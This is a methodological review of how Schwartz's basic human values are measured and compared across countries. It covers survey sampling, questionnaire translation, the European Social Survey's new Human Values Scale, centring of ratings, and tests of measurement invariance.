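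People volunteer for opt-in online panels, often in return for small payments, so nobody knows what chance anyone had of joining. A score from such a panel describes its members, and applying it to the whole country assumes that they resemble everyone else. Other online panels recruit at random. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes one in the United States, for which Pew posts letters to randomly chosen addresses and selects the adult in each household who has the next birthday. In November 2026, 89% of the members Pew approached completed a survey, but the response rate was only 3% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join or had dropped out. Pew's margin of error, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, includes random sampling error but not any bias caused by these losses.

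### The European Social Survey and the World Values Survey

The ESS includes the Human Values Scale (HVS) in every round, but nearly all its countries are European. Round 11 (2023/24) covered 31 countries, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025). In *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026) expected 31 again in Round 12, which began in September 2025. Czechia had too few interviewers in Round 11 and let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, so the ESS provides the Czech answers only in a separate file, as *Final release of Round 11 data* explains.

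The World Values Survey (WVS) covers far more of the world. Its seventh wave and a partner survey, the European Values Study, together included interviews with more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions between 2017 and 2022. However, the WVS's best-known measure of priorities is Inglehart's list of goals for the country, not Schwartz's values.

According to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey*, the eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026. It will take longer in Europe, where the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) schedules a joint survey for 2026–2027. People in different countries may therefore answer the same wave up to three years apart, perhaps with a recession or a change of government in between. Sample sizes also differ. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that the South African team interviewed about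 three times as many people as teams in other countries did, because South Africa's population is so diverse.

### From abstract values to portraits

The SVS asks people to rate abstract values out of context. Schwartz and Bardi accept that this is unsuitable for some of the world's population, and Schwartz reports that people with little or no education have difficulty with it. Schwartz and Bardi checked whether the answers in each sample formed roughly the pattern that the theory predicts. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, several of the ten values were not clearly distinct from one another. Lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation, since the respondents were teachers and students. The 13 more general samples all fit the pattern, but several consisted of city dwellers or people in work, so they are little evidence of how well the SVS would work among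 people who had barely been to school.

Schwartz and others designed the PVQ, with its short portraits, to be simpler. They developed the Hebrew and English versions together, and simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Respondents judge how much the person in the portrait is like them, not how much they are like the person. Schwartz chose this direction because people who started from themselves might think of their many other characteristics, fail to find them in the portrait, and overlook the value they shared.

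*Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, 2001) reported results from representative samples of 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, and from 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 or 14. In all three countries the relations among values resembled Schwartz's circle, despite some overlaps among Black South Africans and Ugandan girls. The earlier South African score in Schwartz and Bardi's general samples came from a few hundred white employees, whereas the PVQ was given to a cross-section of the country in eight languages.

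The researchers also gave both questionnaires to 200 Israeli students. Schwartz and Bardi report that the average importance of the ten values correlated at .95 between the two. Individuals' scores matched less closely, and Schwartz gives correlations among Israeli students of .67 for security and .44 for conformity. Switching questionnaires would therefore hardly change how such a group ranks the values on average, but it could change a particular student's ranking. These students could already cope with the SVS. The same check would be much less informative among the people who most need the PVQ, because a mismatch could mean that their SVS answers were unreliable.

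### Translating the items

By 2001 the SVS existed in 39 languages. Its translators used back-translation, in which one person translates the questionnaire, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and researchers compare the result with the original. This lets researchers check a translation in a language they cannot read, but it can miss a change of meaning. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, describe a new version of the HVS with an item about a person who thinks it important "to develop their own opinions". A German translator might write "entwickeln", which can mean forming an opinion, or "weiterentwickeln", which means developing an existing one further. Both could be translated back as "develop", so the comparison would miss the difference.

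The ESS uses a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretest and documentation). Typically, two translators work independently, then compare their versions with a reviewer who knows about questionnaires. If they had picked different German verbs, they would find out at this review. An adjudicator makes the final choices, and the team tests the translation on respondents and records its decisions.

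The ESS also gives translators notes on what the English means. The note on this item explains that "develop" means building up opinions independently. Translators must still translate the English wording, not substitute their own account of the concept, so that respondents everywhere are asked the same question. An outside company also checked the translations of the new HVS. Hanson and colleagues report that Round 13 will add a version generated by a large language model to the procedure.

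### The new Human Values Scale

In Round 12 (2025–26) the ESS replaced the 21 portraits in the HVS with 20 new ones, partly to reflect Schwartz's refined theory and partly because people will soon answer without an interviewer. Until 2018, interviewers conducted the whole survey face to face. But response rates had been falling, and some countries no longer had enough good interviewers, according to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection*. Nine countries switched to self-completion during the pandemic, with reasonable response rates and acceptable data. Twenty-eight of the 31 countries in Round 12 planned to interview half of their sample and give the other half web or paper questionnaires. From Round 13 (2027–28), self-completion will be the standard method in every country.

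Hanson and colleagues found early evidence in Round 12 that self-completion overrepresents educated people even more than interviews do in many countries, and that it often underrepresents non-citizens. The Round 12 rules for self-completion also exclude anyone who cannot read well enough to answer alone, though in Round 13 an interviewer may help people who could not otherwise take part. Schwartz recommended the portrait questionnaire to the ESS partly because people with little schooling could answer it, but self-completion tends to reach fewer of them.

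Most of the old portraits had two sentences, which could describe different attitudes. The old item for conformity to rules described someone who thinks that people should do what they're told, and that they should follow rules even when nobody is watching. A person who keeps rules but dislikes taking orders can't give one answer that fits both. The new item refers only to never violating rules or regulations. Critics had often complained about such double items, but there is little direct evidence that splitting them helps. *Towards greater validity in Schwartz's portrait values indicator* (2016) compared "split" and "combined" versions of the PVQ among 113 students in sociology classes in Austria and South Africa and got mixed results. The new scale can also give separate scores for Schwartz's 19 narrower values, but it has two items for achievement and only one for each of the other 18.

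The old scale had male and female versions, and the respondent's sex, as recorded by the interviewer, determined which was used. A paper questionnaire would have had to print both, and neither suited non-binary people. The new items all begin "It is important to this person" and use "they" in English. Most other ESS languages have no equivalent, and the neutral forms that do exist can be hard to read or unpopular. Where translators found no good alternative, they could let the pronoun follow the grammatical gender of "person". In French, "la personne" is feminine, so a man who used to read about "il" may now read about "elle".

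Sommer and colleagues also report a pretest in Germany in the summer of 2024, for a German household survey that uses the same scale. Researchers held 21 cognitive interviews, which examine how people understand the questions as well as what they answer. The participants spoke Arabic, German or Russian, and included refugees from Ukraine and elsewhere. Most understood the items, but Ukrainian refugees were unsure what period some items referred to, especially those about security, pleasure and autonomy. Several said that the war and their displacement had changed them, and asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. One comment was that traditions did not matter at the moment, because "we live in a foreign culture", and another was that it was unclear which state the item about a strong state meant.

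In response, the researchers added "now" to the introduction, which asks people how much each person is like them now. This gives everyone the same instruction, but it may tie answers more closely to present circumstances, a drawback in a measure of goals that should apply across situations. A new note tells translators that "the state" means the country where the respondent lives. Respondents don't see the note, so unless the translation makes this clear, a Ukrainian in Berlin may still answer with Ukraine in mind. The 21 interviews could reveal problems like these but not how common they are, and none could test the French "elle".

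Scores from the old and new scales are not directly comparable, because both the content and the format of the items have changed. If a country's conformity score falls between Rounds 11 and 12, this may reflect a change in values or just the word "never" in the new item. Splitting the Round 12 sample does not solve this, because both halves answer the new scale. The split can show how much the switch to self-completion affects the results, though the difference may arise because people answer differently when an interviewer is present or because different people agree to take part. Measuring the effect of the new scale would require the same people to answer both scales, or random groups to answer one each.

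Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of values to stay largely the same, but acknowledge they cannot verify this without the data. The ESS planned to release the Round 12 data in two parts, in November 2026 and April 2027. The first part does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and until it does, researchers cannot test whether the new scale works the same way across the ESS countries.

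## Turning answers into an order of priorities

A completed values questionnaire is a list of ratings, 21 of them in the older version of the European Social Survey's scale. Researchers combine these into a score for each value and then sort the scores. Psychologists disagree about centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from that person's scores. Centring doesn't change the order of one person's values, but it can change which of two people or countries seems to care more about tradition, and it changes how strongly tradition correlates with anything else.

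### From ratings to scores

On the 21-item Human Values Scale, "very much like me" counts as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6, so a low number means a value is important. Researchers first reverse the answers by subtracting each from 7. They then average the items for each value (three for universalism, two for each of the others), subtract the person's average across all 21 items, and rank the results. The SVS needs no reversal, since its ratings already rise with importance. Only 46 of its items count towards the ten values, because Schwartz found that those items had nearly the same meaning across cultures.

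The German social science institute GESIS publishes the average answer to each item in the 2012 round of the European Social Survey. The table shows the steps applied to the German averages, with the scores already reversed. The German average across all 21 items was 4.30.

| Value | Averages of its items | Value score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.03, 5.37 | 5.20 | +.90 |
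| Universalism | 5.07, 4.91, 4.95 | 4.98 | +.68 |
| Self-direction | 4.59, 5.12 | 4.86 | +.56 |
| Security | 4.58, 4.74 | 4.66 | +.36 |
| Tradition | 4.39, 4.17 | 4.28 | −.02 |
| Hedonism | 4.61, 3.93 | 4.27 | −.03 |
| Achievement | 3.76, 4.12 | 3.94 | −.36 |
| Conformity | 3.49, 4.11 | 3.80 | −.50 |
| Stimulation | 4.13, 2.86 | 3.50 | −.80 |
| Power | 2.70, 3.67 | 3.19 | −1.11 |

The order is the same in the last two columns, because centring took 4.30 off every score. Tradition and hedonism are practically tied.

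Each value has so few items that a single one can move it up or down the list. Power comes last largely because few Germans saw themselves in the person who wants to be rich (average 2.70). The other power item, about getting respect and having people do what one says, averaged 3.67. On that item alone, power would rank above stimulation.

Six of the ten labels are in the wrong rows in GESIS's table of reference norms, which readers might use to skip the arithmetic. The German score beside "Security" is actually the score for power, so a reader who trusted the table would conclude that Germans value security least of the ten values.

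### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way regardless of an item's content. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with items. On a portrait questionnaire, an acquiescent person rates nearly every person described as similar to themselves, which raises all their scores. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, which widens the gaps between a person's scores.

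Both habits vary between countries. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen reported in 2004 that they were more common in Greece, Italy and Spain than in Britain, France and Germany. In the European Social Survey's values data, Strack and Dobewall also found that people in some countries tended to agree more with every item than people in others did.

Schooling may be part of the reason. Borg and Bardi, who object to centring, cite a study of personality ratings by Rammstedt, Goldberg and Borg. Among people with little formal education, the five traits that psychologists expect appeared only after the researchers corrected for each person's average rating.

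Acquiescence is easier to detect in personality questionnaires, because many contain opposite statements. Someone who agrees both that they are talkative and that they are quiet is probably agreeing out of habit. The Human Values Scale has no such pairs, since every portrait describes a person who finds something important. A high average may therefore reflect either acquiescence or, as Moors and colleagues warned, sincere concern about many things.

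### What centring does

Suppose Ana rates benevolence, security and power at 6, 5 and 4, and Ben rates them at 5, 4 and 3. Ana's average is 5 and Ben's is 4. After centring, both have the profile +1, 0, −1.

Centring has removed an error if Ana just tends to choose higher numbers, but it has removed a real difference between her and Ben if she cares more than he does about all three values. A researcher can't tell from the six ratings which is true. In the extreme case, someone who answers 6 throughout and someone who answers 3 throughout both end up with zero for every value.

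Centring does not correct for extreme responding. *Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022) gives a table in which one rater scores five stimuli at 9, 10, 9, 8 and 10, and another scores them at 10, 15, 10, 5 and 15. After centring, the two sets of scores have the same pattern, but the second rater's gaps are five times as wide. Dividing each rater's centred scores by their standard deviation, a measure of spread, would make the two sets identical.

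Schwartz advises against the further step of dividing by the spread of a person's answers. He assumes that wide gaps between answers are real and that some people distinguish more sharply than others between what matters to them and what doesn't. Dividing also magnifies random error, most of all for people who gave nearly the same answer to every item.

### Scores that must add up to zero

After a researcher subtracts a person's average from each of their scores, the scores add up to zero. This makes them ipsative, like the rankings and best-worst scores described earlier, and it affects the correlations between values even if the values are unrelated.

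Suppose there are k scores with the same variance s², and call the average correlation between them r. The variance of their sum is

ks² + k(k − 1)rs².

Everyone's sum is zero, so this variance is zero too, and therefore

r = −1/(k − 1).

Ten centred values with equal variances must correlate at −1/9, or about −.11, on average. Schwartz's four wider groups, centred in the same way, would have to average −1/3. If people rated ten values completely at random, the centred scores would still correlate at −.11, so a correlation of that size between two centred values is no sign that they conflict. (The result is only approximate for the Human Values Scale, because universalism has three items and counts for slightly more in the average that researchers subtract.)

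In the full 2012 European sample of 54,673 people, 98% of the correlations between raw ratings of the ten values were positive, and the average correlation was .27.

A similar constraint applies to correlations with anything outside the questionnaire. If the centred scores have about the same variance, their correlations with income, health or any other measure must add up to roughly zero, so if some values correlate positively with good health, others must correlate negatively with it.

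Centred scores also cause a problem in regression and factor analysis, because any nine of the ten scores determine the tenth. A regression that includes all ten therefore has no unique solution. The researcher has to leave one value out, and each remaining coefficient then depends on which one. GESIS recommends raw scores when several values are predictors in the same model, because the regression itself compares people who gave similar ratings to the other values. This works less well if the model includes only two or three of the ten.

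*Factor analysis of ipsative data*, a simulation study, explains that classical factor analysis cannot handle ipsative scores because their table of covariances is singular, meaning that some of its contents are redundant. Adapted procedures exist, but the study urges caution in using them, especially when the researcher may have specified too few factors. Like the rankings in the 1980 experiment, ipsative scores also tend to produce factors that set some values against others. GESIS therefore recommends raw scores for studying the structure of values, and centred scores for comparing priorities or correlating individual values with other measures. The manual for Schwartz's newer questionnaire of 57 portraits, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), also specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

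### The dispute over centring

Schwartz gives two reasons for correcting ratings. People differ systematically in how they use the scale, so uncorrected comparisons between them are inaccurate. His theory also holds that the relative importance of values guides what people do, so researchers should measure relative importance. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he adds that researchers can derive relative importance from ratings, which measure absolute importance. He describes holding each person's average rating constant statistically as the most common correction. Centring is the alternative and usually gives similar results.

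The main objection to centering is that a person's average rating may mean something. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that people with high averages may be more "value-guided", meaning that values in general play a larger part in their lives. Centering could therefore discard a good deal of information. In six samples, the average rating was almost identical to the main dimension on which people's answers differed, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance.

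Borg and Bardi then compared raw and centred scores in the 2012 European data.

| Measure | Average rating of all values | Self-direction, raw | Self-direction, centred | Tradition, raw | Tradition, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of direction in life | .22 | .23 | .11 | .06 | −.07 |
| Feeling positive about oneself | .24 | .23 | .09 | .04 | −.12 |
| General health | .14 | .18 | .11 | −.10 | −.22 |
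| Religiosity | .11 | −.03 | −.13 | .33 | .30 |

All ten raw value scores correlated positively with a sense of direction in life. After centring, five of these correlations were negative and none was above .11. Centring made little difference to the correlation between tradition and religiosity, which depends more on that particular value than on values in general. It more than doubled the size of the correlation between tradition and health. However, a high centred score for tradition also means low scores for values such as stimulation and hedonism, which were associated with better health, so the larger correlation does not mean that tradition is twice as bad for health.

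These results fit Borg and Bardi's idea, but they would also fit acquiescence, since a person who agrees that most portraits are like them may also agree that they feel positive about themselves. The average rating correlated more strongly with such statements than with health, which people judged on a scale from very bad to very good. But it still correlated with health at .14, so a habit of agreeing with statements is probably not the whole explanation. Borg and Bardi also cite He and van de Vijver, who found that response styles overlap with personality and values and advised against correcting for them.

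When Borg and Bardi forced the ten values into a perfect circle, centred scores fitted better than raw ones in all six samples. This result could support either side. Supporters of centring can say it removes noise that obscures the circle. But centring also means that a higher score on one value lowers the scores on the others, which is bound to favour a theory of competing values.

A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Write a person's rating of value j as

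rating = vⱼ + c,

where vⱼ is how much the person really cares about the value and c is their habit of rating high or low. Call the average of the person's true values m. Their average rating is then m + c, and the centred score is vⱼ − m.

This difference is by definition the value's priority, so centring is right for comparing priorities. It is less suitable for measuring absolute importance. The raw score differs from vⱼ by c and the centred score differs from it by m, so centring is more accurate only if people vary more in their rating habits than in how much they care about values overall. The ratings contain only the sum of m and c, so further analysis of them cannot show which varies more.

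Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, used simulated data, in which the true values were known, to test what happens when researchers do not centre. When the answers contained a common component, such as a response style, centring gave more accurate scores unless the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. This exception follows from the model, because if people who care about one value tend to care about the rest, m varies a lot from person to person, and centring removes that variation.

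Rudnev's 2020 preprint, *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, describes the opposite risk, that raw scores can be biased. This happened when the common component varied a lot relative to the individual values, or when the values were negatively correlated. Rudnev also found that no single explanation of the common component, such as response style, a wish to look good or a general level of motivation, had been shown to account for it alone. Schwartz reports evidence from Finland and Israel against the second explanation, since people who present themselves in a flattering light did not rate values as more important. Rudnev concludes that no general advice is possible and that researchers need a theory of the common component in their own data.

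As a reasonable default, researchers who ask whether Germans give security a higher priority than Italians do should centre the ratings, because their question is about relative importance. Those who ask whether people with strong values are happier should use raw ratings, because centring removes differences in how strongly people hold values overall. For correlations with single values, it makes sense to report both versions, since the results can differ considerably. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which power correlated with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −.57 with centred ratings and −.25 with raw ones.

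### Simple averages and factor scores

A simple average gives each item the same weight. A factor score uses the correlations between items to estimate how closely each item is related to the underlying value, gives more weight to the more closely related items, and partly accounts for random error.

*Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe* (Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) compared additive indexes with factor scores as measures of Schwartz's seven cultural orientations. The researchers used six rounds of the European Social Survey and a model that separates differences between individuals from differences between countries. Factor scores correlated somewhat more strongly than the indexes with national characteristics that should be related to culture. But the orientations in two pairs were so closely correlated that the researchers had to merge each pair.

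Individual values are also hard to separate. Dülmer and colleagues review earlier analyses that could separate only seven of the ten values with the 21 items, after merging power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. In GESIS's German data, power and achievement correlated at .98 once the model allowed for measurement error. GESIS counts this as support for the theory, in which the two are neighbours, but it also means the scale can hardly distinguish people who care about power from people who care about achievement. The German averages for the two values still differ by .75. Merging the values would lose little information about individuals, but it would hide this clear gap in the average ranking.

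Simple averages are easier to compare across studies than factor scores. Factor weights depend on the sample and the model, so the same answers can produce different scores in different studies. Widaman and Revelle, in a reply to a defender of factor scores, stress that sum scores, which also weight items equally, make results easier to compare.

Researchers usually set the average of every factor to zero, so the scores show who cares more than others about benevolence but not whether people care more about benevolence than about power. Standardising each value separately has the same effect. In studies that follow people over time, it can also hide change, as Moeller (2015) warns in *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*. If everyone came to value security more, but the researcher standardised the scores afresh each year, average security would appear unchanged.

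### When the average and the majority disagree

Even if every rating is accurate, ranking values by their average rating may not give the order that most people would choose. Suppose two people rate value X at 5 and value Y at 4, while a third rates X at 1 and Y at 5. Y has the higher average, about 4.3 compared with 3.7 for X, although two of the three people rate X higher.

| Person | X | Y | Puts first |
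|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | X |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | Y |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | Y |
| Average | 4.67 | 4.33 | |

Ana rates X three points above Y, while Ben and Carla each rate Y one point above X. X therefore has the higher average, although two of the three people put Y first. Centring cannot change this, because it subtracts the same amount from both of a person's ratings and leaves the gap between them the same.

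Unlike a majority count, an average takes account of how strongly people prefer one value to another. If Ana's three points reflect a much stronger preference than Ben's one, there is a case for letting her outweigh the other two. But if Ana is an extreme responder, she outweighs them because of how she fills in questionnaires. If all three had ranked the values instead, Y would have come first.

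A published national order based on average ratings does not show what most people in that country put first. Researchers who have the individual answers can easily report both the averages and, for each pair of values, the share of people who rated one above the other. Those shares may not produce an order, because majority preferences among three or more values can form a cycle.

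## Testing whether scores mean the same in every country

If tradition averages 4.2 in one country and 4.0 in another, people in the first may care more about tradition, or their translation of the questionnaire may use a milder word that is easier to agree with. Researchers try to rule out the second explanation by testing for measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group. Schwartz's questionnaires usually pass the weaker tests but fail the stricter one required for comparing averages.

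### The measurement model

The tests treat each answer as an imperfect sign of something nobody can observe directly. For one person's answer to one item, the model is

answer = τ + λη + e.

Here η is how much the person cares about the value. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose η is zero, and e is error. In *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, each country can have its own τ and λ, so two people who care equally about a value may give different answers because they live in different countries.

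*Correction for measurement error in invariance testing* distinguishes three sources of differences in what scores mean across countries. Construct bias arises when the concept differs between cultures. For example, believing that outside forces control one's life has a negative connotation in individualistic cultures but a positive one in collectivistic cultures. Method bias comes from how people answer, including their response styles, or from how researchers run the survey. Item bias affects a single question, often because of its translation.

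Because nobody can observe η, it has no natural unit or zero point. Researchers often set the unit by fixing one item's loading at 1, and the zero point by fixing the average of η at zero in one country. They then estimate the other countries' averages relative to that one.

### Three levels of invariance

Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same value in every country. *Bringing values back in* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) also requires substantial loadings and correlations below 1 between values, since two values that correlate perfectly would be indistinguishable. If configural invariance holds, researchers can say, for example, that people in all the countries distinguish security from stimulation, but cannot yet compare any numbers across countries.

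Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Unequal loadings imply different units of measurement, as *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* explains. Suppose that in two countries, support for immigration falls by 0.3 for each unit of η for tradition, but the tradition item has a loading of 1 in the first country and 0.5 in the second. Ignoring measurement error, a one-point difference in answers then reflects one unit of η in the first country and two in the second, so support falls by 0.3 per point in the first and 0.6 in the second, although the real relationship is the same. With metric invariance, researchers can compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients, but still not averages.

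Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are also equal. Differences between countries' average answers then reflect differences in η, so researchers can compare averages.

The table shows what happens when just one intercept differs. People in countries A and B care equally about a value, and both items have a loading of 1. Every intercept is 0 except the one for item 2 in country B, which is 0.4.

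| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True average importance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average answer to item 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average answer to item 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Average score for the value | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The score is 0.2 higher in country B, although people there care no more about the value. If they cared 0.2 less, the two scores would be equal despite a real difference. Centring the scores by subtracting the overall average hardly reduces the error. On a questionnaire with 21 items, the faulty item raises that average by only 0.4/21, or about 0.02, so an error of 0.18 remains.

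Many researchers accept partial scalar invariance, which requires at least two items per value to have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. The other items may differ, but the model has to allow for the differences. Davidov and colleagues therefore advise taking the averages from the model instead of averaging the raw answers, which would still include the faulty items.

### What the standard test can detect

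The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit the measurement model to all the countries at once, then require equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits after each step. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit and .90 is a conventional minimum. Chen proposed a widely used rule in 2007 that a drop in CFI of more than .01 between steps counts against invariance. Researchers also check other fit measures.

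These limits are conventions, and some researchers use much looser ones. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) accepts a CFI above .80 if other measures are also good enough. Davidov and colleagues rejected a model with a CFI of .82, which would meet this looser CFI limit.

A habit of agreeing that raises every answer equally can also pass a test of scalar invariance, because the test compares items with each other. In the example above, it can detect that answers to item 2 are higher in country B than answers to item 1 would predict. But if both intercepts were 0.4 higher, the answers would look the same as if people in country B cared 0.4 more about the value, and the model would fit perfectly.

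For the same reason, researchers cannot test a value measured by only one item. Nearly all the narrower values on the European Social Survey's new scale have just one item each, so researchers will have to group the items into broader values before testing them.

### Exact tests in 20, two and eight countries

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz tested the original 21-item scale on 39,596 people in 20 countries, using the first round of the European Social Survey. When they analysed each country separately, they could distinguish only five to eight values, depending on the country. For the joint analysis, they used the seven values that remain after the three mergers described earlier, and let four items also reflect a second value.

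The CFI was .91 for configural invariance and stayed at .91 when they required equal loadings. It fell to .82 when they also required equal intercepts, so they rejected scalar invariance, although another fit measure still looked good. They concluded that people in the 20 countries probably understood the values in similar ways, but that researchers should not compare the averages of all seven values across all 20.

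The model fit smaller sets of countries better. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues reached an acceptable fit after letting the intercepts of five items differ. All five belonged to the merged values, which have four or five items each, so every value kept at least two items with equal intercepts. By the model's estimates, Spaniards attached more importance than Danes to security (by 0.91 on the six-point scale) and to power and achievement (0.42), while Danes attached more to hedonism (0.40). The other values differed by at most 0.12.

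Scores for Danes and Belgians were also comparable on all seven values, but scores for Belgians and Spaniards were comparable on only five, excluding hedonism and stimulation. So even if countries A and B are comparable on a value, and B and C are too, A and C may not be. A researcher therefore cannot rank many countries by linking comparable pairs.

The 21-item scale has few items per value, which makes it harder to find two that work the same way across countries. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*, gave the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to 602 students in Germany and 602 in Poland. They repeated the analysis with only the 21 items that matched or most resembled those in the European survey. Nine of the ten values, all but stimulation, reached partial scalar invariance with all 40 items, compared with seven when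 only 21 were used.

Both results came from the same respondents, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap. But the longer questionnaire can pass more easily, because a value needs only two matching items, whether it has two items or six. Cieciuch and Davidov still had to drop an item about equal treatment from it, because the item was meant to measure universalism but measured benevolence better in both countries. They also dropped an item about forgiving, which was only weakly related to benevolence in Poland.

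Each item in the questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 narrower values was a single sentence instead of a pair. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale*, tested an early version on 3,011 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. They reported scalar invariance across nearly all the countries for ten of the 19 values.

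Seven values did not reach it in any country: tradition, both kinds of conformity, humility, face, achievement and dependability. The first five belong to conservation or lie on its borders. The evidence of comparability was weakest for tradition and conformity, which would especially interest someone comparing religious countries with secular ones.

### Allowing small differences

Exact tests require loadings and intercepts to be identical, but a difference of 0.02 between two intercepts would hardly affect any conclusion. Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov proposed a test of approximate invariance that allows for small differences. Their test is Bayesian: researchers state in advance how large they expect the differences to be, and the calculation combines this expectation with the data.

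The method assumes that the differences between countries average zero and are mostly small. A typical choice is a normal distribution with a variance of 0.01. Its standard deviation is 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should be within 0.2 of zero. The difference of 0.4 in the worked example would be four standard deviations from zero.

If the small differences vary at random, they partly cancel out. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for each item, the error in a two-item average would typically be about 0.07. That hardly matters for the 0.91 gap between Denmark and Spain on security, but it matters for gaps of 0.10. The assumption fails if the differences run in one direction, for instance because translators in several related languages all chose a milder word.

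Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, applied this method to the data from the eight countries. All 19 values passed, including the seven that had failed the exact test everywhere.

Stimulation, achievement and humility passed only after the researchers doubled the permitted variance to 0.02. Tradition barely passed, because the model counted as acceptable if a certain interval contained zero, and for tradition the interval ran from −0.6 to 76.6. Even where a value passed as a whole, individual items could differ by more than expected. For example, the intercept of an item about being creative did so in Finland and Poland.

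Cieciuch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much variance to allow, and they consider it too early to recommend that everyone switch to the approximate test. They also used convenience samples, which they describe as students. Because researchers can relax the test until a value passes, it is most useful when they set the variance limit beforehand and explain how large an error it would permit.

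*Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the European Social Survey's 21-item scale. It tested the four wider groups of values, using data from 274,447 people in the 15 countries that had taken part in all six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement were approximately invariant in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation were approximately invariant across only some of the countries. The large sample makes random error very small, but it does not reduce bias from a mistranslated item, because everyone in the country reads the same translation.

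### Alignment

Alignment, another method from Asparouhov and Muthén, instead suits data in which most items work the same way in every country but a few differ a lot. It starts with a model in which each country has its own loadings and intercepts. The country averages and variances are then set to leave as few large differences in those loadings and intercepts across countries as possible.

Suppose a value has three items with loadings of 1. Countries A and B have the same average answers to the first two items, but the average for the third is 0.4 higher in B. People in both countries may care equally about the value, with the third item biased by 0.4. Or people in B may care 0.13 more, which leaves unexplained differences of about −0.13, −0.13 and 0.27 on the three items.

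The method in effect adds up the square roots of the absolute differences. The total is about 0.63 for the first explanation and 1.25 for the second, so the method selects the first.

Alignment therefore treats the difference that most items share as the real difference between countries. If two of the three items were biased upward by 0.4 in country B, people in B would appear to care 0.4 more and the one sound item would appear faulty. With two items there is no majority. In the worked example at the start, the scores fit equally well if item 2 is too high in country B, or if people in B care 0.4 more and item 1 is too low. Most values on the older European scale have this problem because they are measured with only two items.

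Alignment can also show that a comparison is unsafe. *School Relational Cohesion, Gender-inequitable Attitudes, and Bullying Perpetration Across 15 Education Systems* applies the method to a scale of adolescents' gender stereotypes. About 48% of the loadings and intercepts differed between the 15 education systems, roughly twice the conventional limit. The researchers therefore advise against using the scale to rank countries by how traditional their adolescents are.

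### Forty-nine cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports the largest test of the 19-value questionnaire. The test covered 53,472 people and 32 language versions of the latest questionnaire. The groups came from every inhabited continent, making it much broader than the European tests. However, most groups were convenience samples, and sample sizes ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States.

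The table gives the CFI for each wider group of values. The self-enhancement figures come from a model that Schwartz and Cieciuch adjusted to allow for two pairs of very similar items, because the original model did not fit well enough.

| Values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | .953 | .947 | .877 |
| Openness to change | .941 | .930 | .823 |
| Conservation | .940 | .933 | .865 |
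| Self-enhancement, adjusted | .963 | .942 | .820 |

Requiring equal loadings made little difference to the fit of the first three models. Schwartz and Cieciuch describe the adjusted self-enhancement model as close to acceptable at the metric level, though its CFI fell by .021, twice the usual limit. Requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by .068 to .122, far more than the limit in every case. They had not expected scalar invariance in so many groups, and they did not publish norms because comparing the groups' averages would be misleading.

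The measure of self-enhancement worked worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs. Across all the groups, the original self-enhancement model tended to fit better where the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, was higher (a correlation of .55). Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people distinguish less sharply between achievement, wealth and control over others where life is less secure.

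The results of these studies are not directly comparable because their models differ. Davidov and colleagues analysed all the values together, so an item meant for one value could worsen the model's fit if it was also related to another. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed each wider group of values separately, and the Bayesian test of the 19 values analysed them one at a time. Separate tests miss some problems that a joint test would find, so better results do not necessarily mean a better questionnaire.

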